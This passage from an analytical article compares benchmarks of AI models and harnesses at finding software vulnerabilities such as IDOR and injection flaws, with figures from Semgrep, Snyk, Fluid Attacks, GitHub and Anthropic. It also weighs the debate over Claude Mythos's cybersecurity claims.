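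Combining models helped little. All five together found 8 of the 27 IDORs, one more than Kimi K2.7 alone. Semgrep Multimodal found two of the 19 they missed. Semgrep attributes about half of the misses to permission logic spread along the path of a request. The others were in simple code. The models found the textbook IDOR in the function for downloading files but missed flaws with the same structure in the functions for documents, prompts and tools.

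Semgrep concluded that the models had learned the textbook pattern and not a general way of reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with its other conclusion, that none of them was simply matching patterns. The renaming test doesn't show which is right, because Semgrep's published example of renamed code still contains the name `get_file_by_id`, which reveals that the function fetches a file. The patching test shows that a model detects the ownership check when it is present, but only in places it was already examining.

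Semgrep acknowledges that the audit covers one repository with five runs per model and does not measure precision again, and that the patching test provides no information about the flaws the models missed. All three open-weight models ran in the same harness (the software that gives a model its tools and code), while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each ran in a different one, so the harnesses may partly explain the gap in stability.

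Semgrep also says that recall was meaningfully higher on its other repositories, but this isn't obvious for every model. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), which covers all four repositories, recall was 14% for Opus 4.8 and 16% for GLM-5.2, but 38% for the newer Claude Opus 5.

Semgrep also ran a short trial on server-side request forgery in the same repository, using only GLM-5.2. The model again flagged none of the safe look-alikes and scored 0.80 on renaming. But over repeated scans it found 5.6% of the real flaws, compared with 22% for IDOR, and its stability was half as high. Semgrep does not say how many request forgery flaws the repository contains. One flaw out of 18 would give 5.6%, so the scores for sound reasoning may be based on a single finding.

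## Later tests and the argument over AI's cyber capability

Semgrep seems to have made the most public use of its 2025 study, usually to argue that AI needs rule-based scanning alongside it. *Evaluating AI Vulnerability Detection* (DeLancey, 2025), an article that Semgrep sponsored on the developer site DZone, repeated the results and concluded that "hybrid systems can win". In *Finding logic and auth vulns with AI*, a talk to the Los Angeles chapter of the software security organisation OWASP, Semgrep's head of AI engineering, Buchanan (2026), cited the study as evidence that AI models are better at logic flaws and poor at data flows, then introduced Semgrep's own combined product. The study was also a week 6 reading for the course CS146S. One reader's published notes, in Chinese, summarise Semgrep's conclusion as a case for combining language models with traditional scanning.

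No named researcher seems to have published a detailed criticism of the study. Few academic papers have cited it, though Yang and colleagues cite its follow-up.

The 2025 study did not test a scanner, so it is weak support for combining tools. Scanner rules also have weaknesses. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) ran Semgrep's rules on vulnerable C and C++ code and on fixed code. The rules flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the fixed ones, so an alarm was no evidence that the flaw was there. Semgrep may well do better on Python web applications, which that test did not cover.

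### Semgrep's 2026 benchmark

Unlike the 2025 study, Semgrep's 2026 IDOR benchmark measures recall. By August it consisted of 275 hand-reviewed places in four codebases, of which 144 were real IDORs and 131 were not. On 25 August Semgrep published results for configurations outside its own harness. The post counts 17 of them, but its tables list 16. This is a selection, with Semgrep's own product in the last row, from a post by Semgrep (2026) two days later:

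| Configuration | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.8% | 34.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 23.5% | 36.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | 82.6% | 16.0% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.0% | 14.3% | 23.6% |
| Claude Mythos, in Claude Security | 80.0% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| Semgrep Multimodal | 57.5% | 59.9% | 57.1% |

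Outside Semgrep's harness, precision ranged from 68% to 89% and recall from 7% to 38%. The main weakness in these results is missed bugs, whereas the obvious problem in 2025 was false alarms. Even Opus 5 missed more than 60% of the known IDORs.

These precision figures are three to four times Claude Code's 22% on IDOR in 2025. Models have probably improved a good deal, but the two tests can't show by how much. They used different code, and precision varied widely between applications even within the 2025 study. The prompts also differed. Semgrep's 2026 version describes what IDORs look like, lists things to skip and recommends a search strategy.

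The change in scoring may matter most. In 2025 people judged every report, so every wrong one lowered precision. In 2026 software matched most models' reports to the labels, and the August posts do not explain what happens to a report that matches none of the 275. If Semgrep leaves such reports out, false alarms in unlabelled places do not lower a model's precision. Counting them all as wrong would penalise a model for finding real vulnerabilities that the labels miss. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) judged three open models against the rule-based scanner Bandit, and could not credit them with promising findings that Bandit had not reported.

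Small differences between scores in the benchmark mean little. Semgrep wrote that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, beat Mythos on both precision and recall. But GLM 5.2 cost $4.29 per run and $0.23 per real finding, which works out to 19 real findings, compared with 20 for Mythos. GLM's recall of 16.0% matches 19 out of 119, not 19 out of 144, and the precision and recall of eight other configurations also fit a total of 119. Semgrep seems to have scored most models against an older, shorter list of real IDORs than the one it used for Mythos. If so, GLM's apparent lead in recall comes from the shorter list.

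GLM 5.2's F1 score also changed, from 39% in Semgrep's June post, *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), to 27% in August. Semgrep had warned that the June result was "one task, one dataset, one run", and the August post does not explain the drop. The June headline was that GLM had beaten Claude. The post's text gave Claude Code 32%, while its table gave 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with later versions of Opus. A 12-point drop is enough to put GLM behind all three figures. The table also lists Codex as GPT-5.5's harness, with a note that a colleague "assumes, does not know" this.

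### New tests of injection flaws

Semgrep's retests centre on IDOR, so they do not settle the other half of its 2025 summary, that agents do badly when they have to follow data through a program. Two of Semgrep's competitors have tested this claim and got very different results.

*How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, by five Snyk employees, tested tools on 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications. The largest groups were cross-site scripting (19), path traversal (16), command injection (13) and SQL injection (13). To get credit for most flaws that crossed files, a tool had to locate both the source and the sink to within two lines. Snyk's scanner found 89 of the 108 and Claude Code with Opus 5 found 85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Together they found 101, which is better evidence for combining the two than anything in the 2025 study.

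In Snyk's test, the scanner's 16 extra findings were mostly within single files, while seven of Claude Code's 12 extra findings crossed files. This is surprising because tracing data through a program is supposed to be the scanner's strength. The test may overstate how well both tools perform. Some of the flaws came from deliberately vulnerable demonstration programs, and the researchers had planted others with an AI coding assistant, so they may be easier to spot than flaws that developers make by accident.

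Coding agents did far worse in a test by the security company Fluid Attacks. According to Moya, in *Fluid Attacks' AI SAST outperformed coding agents in our vulnerability benchmark*, the company mixed 100 publicly known vulnerabilities, half SQL injection and half cross-site scripting, with 100 harmless decoys. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 found eight of the vulnerabilities, all SQL injection. Codex with GPT-5.5 found nine, two of them cross-site scripting. Together, the agents flagged only two decoys.

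The size of the code probably explains much of this. It came to about 98 million lines in 68 versions of 52 programs, or roughly 1.4 million lines per version, while the largest application in Semgrep's 2025 study had 250,000. Each agent got one prompt for a whole codebase and may never have opened most of the relevant files. The near-perfect precision was measured only on the 200 labelled snippets, so the number of false alarms elsewhere is unknown.

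Fluid Attacks' own scanner, running on the small model gpt-5-mini, came first. It found 72 of the 100 real flaws but also flagged 66 of the 100 decoys, so it barely distinguished between them. Its F1 score was 0.61, lower than the 0.67 a program would get by flagging all 200 snippets.

GitHub's security researchers ran their own harness on 40 repositories, mostly web applications with many users. A model first suggested possible flaws and then audited each suggestion. It confirmed 38 of 241 suggestions about IDOR and access control (16%), 17 of 131 about cross-site scripting (13%) and none of nine about SQL injection. GitHub concluded that language models are particularly good at finding logic bugs. These rates only weakly support that conclusion, because the model was checking its own suggestions and the rates for the two large categories hardly differ.

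GitHub's manual check is more useful, although it does not break the results down by type. Of 91 distinct findings, 20 were false, 52 were real but too minor to report, and 19 were serious enough to report. Precision was therefore 78% counting every real flaw, or 21% counting only the 19 serious ones.

### Model or harness?

Semgrep's main conclusion from its 2026 tests is that the harness matters more than the model. As evidence, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses. Semgrep's own harness uses static analysis to list an application's endpoints, then gives them to the model one at a time.

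Semgrep sells one of those harnesses, and the comparison depends heavily on it. Recall probably ranged from about 11% in Codex Security, OpenAI's scanner, to 25% with a plain prompt and 72% in Semgrep's product. Without Semgrep's product, the highest recall is little more than twice the lowest. Recall also varied 5.7-fold between models given only a prompt, so the same data support the importance of the model almost as strongly as that of the harness.

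The 72% is uncertain, because two days later Semgrep gave its product's recall as 59.9%. That is still more than four times Mythos's recall, and of the 63 real IDORs that only Semgrep's product found, 40 turned up in all three of its runs. But the product also raises more false alarms. At 57.5% precision, finding about 86 real IDORs means about 64 false alarms, while Mythos had 20 real findings and five false ones. A team with time to check 150 reports should prefer Semgrep's longer list.

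Part of the harness's advantage came from a weak baseline. In April, Buchanan's slides claimed that the harness found eight times as many true positives as Claude alone, using the small model Haiku 4.5. By June, the advantage over Opus 4.8 was 3.5-fold. Semgrep explained that it had improved the plain models' prompt, roughly doubling their recall.

Other tests also found that the harness had large effects, not all of them good. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) compared tools for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). With a Claude Sonnet model, the PentAGI harness had 17 points higher recall than the Strix harness but 26 points lower precision. A harness can also make a model miss flaws it could otherwise find. Claude Code's built-in review command excludes or restricts three types of vulnerability. In Snyk's test, the command found 9 of 20 flaws of those types,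 while the same model found 16 with an ordinary audit prompt.

Anthropic, which sells models, wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities without custom scaffolding or specialised prompting. In December 2026 it published a more careful test, *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, which reported that the simplest methods worked best. Logic bugs, such as IDORs, break rules about how a program should behave, often without causing a crash or any other failure that a tool could detect.

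The test used 21 known bugs in four software libraries. To get credit for a bug, a model had to produce an input that made the unpatched and patched versions behave differently. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives the results for Claude Mythos 5:

| Method | Given only the code | Also told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
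| The model writes informal proofs that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing (running the program on masses of generated inputs) | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution (calculating which inputs reach which code) | 0 | 2 |

In the last case, the model spotted 13 bugs by reading the code, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them.

The researchers also gave the code-review task to nine models, without telling them the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. This is the best evidence in the dispute that the model matters, because the method stayed the same. But telling Mythos 5 which rule to check raised its score from 11 to 20, and a good prompt or harness provides much of its benefit through that kind of guidance. Anthropic's result does not contradict Semgrep's, because none of the four methods resembled Semgrep's and a compression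 library has no web endpoints to list.

Clint Gibler, who co-wrote the 2025 study and whom Semgrep described in June 2026 as Cyber Lead at OpenAI, takes a middle position, arguing that the model, prompt, scaffolding and budget all matter. A better model can match earlier results with less scaffolding, and better scaffolding improves its results further. For a buyer, the question is how much risk a tool removes at what price. Gibler's position fits the evidence better than either company's.

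### Mythos in the field and on the benchmark

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic limited access to about 50 organisations so that they could repair important software first. According to ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026), Microsoft credited Mythos in internal slides with finding 90 critical and 141 important bugs in its collaboration software, SharePoint, in April alone. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs that month and attributed 271 of them to Mythos.

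In August, Mythos found 20 of the 144 IDORs in Semgrep's benchmark, or 14%. This result and the count of 231 flaws in SharePoint can both be right, because nobody knows how many flaws SharePoint contained. The 231 may be most of them or a small part. A tool that finds only 14% of flaws would still find 280 in code that has 2,000.

The benchmark covers only one type of flaw, the IDOR, in four codebases. Several of the discoveries Anthropic highlighted were in low-level code such as the operating system OpenBSD, where a mistake can often crash the program, which makes it easier to notice. With an IDOR, the program instead returns a normal page to the wrong person. The test conditions also differed. Semgrep could use Mythos only inside Claude Security, Anthropic's scanner, which looks for many types of flaw, while the plain models had a prompt about IDORs.

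In June, Claude Security with Opus 4.8 scored 12% recall and 64% precision on Semgrep's test. In a later run with Mythos, recall was only two points higher, but precision rose to 80%. The labels seem to have changed between the two runs, so the comparison is only a hint, but it agrees with *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on benchmarks that mostly test writing exploits, or attacks that use a flaw. For finding flaws, Epoch AI thought the gain was probably more in reducing false alarms and judging severity.

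Epoch AI also examined 21 organisations' published vulnerabilities. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models with the same budget might have found many of the same bugs.

Both sides of the argument over Mythos have used the same figures. Anthropic ran the model on 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 90.8% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The 1,900 were probably not a random sample and may have been the most promising, so the rate for the full set could be lower. The sceptic Ottenheimer (2026) compared the 23,019 with 75 fixes and advised company boards not to pay extra for Mythos. The number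 of fixes is a poor measure of what the model can find, because it depends largely on how fast people can check, report and repair bugs. Microsoft's engineers, for example, believed the bugs were real but could not keep up with them.

Sceptics had a stronger case when they complained about anecdotes. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* said the announcement came with "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes", and a list of successes does not show how often a model fails. Their favourite counterexample is curl, a widely used download tool, in which Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools, but several AI scanners had already checked curl, so there was less left to find. The maintainer's doubts were limited to Mythos. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* quotes the maintainer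 as writing that AI tools are "significantly better" than traditional code analysers at finding security flaws.

Another dispute is whether older or cheaper models could have found Mythos's bugs. The security company AISLE gave eight models the relevant code from two of the showcase discoveries, with hints about what to look for. All eight recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully explained the subtler flaw in OpenBSD. Sceptics widely cited this as proof that Mythos was nothing special. Semgrep then gave models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 less help, supplying the right files and asking them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and most attempts still failed when Semgrep pointed to the exact function. This experiment is evidence for Anthropic's side, although Semgrep's August benchmark supports the sceptics. Semgrep's test is closer to the real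 task than AISLE's, because someone searching for an unknown flaw has no such hints, but Semgrep still told the models which file to read.
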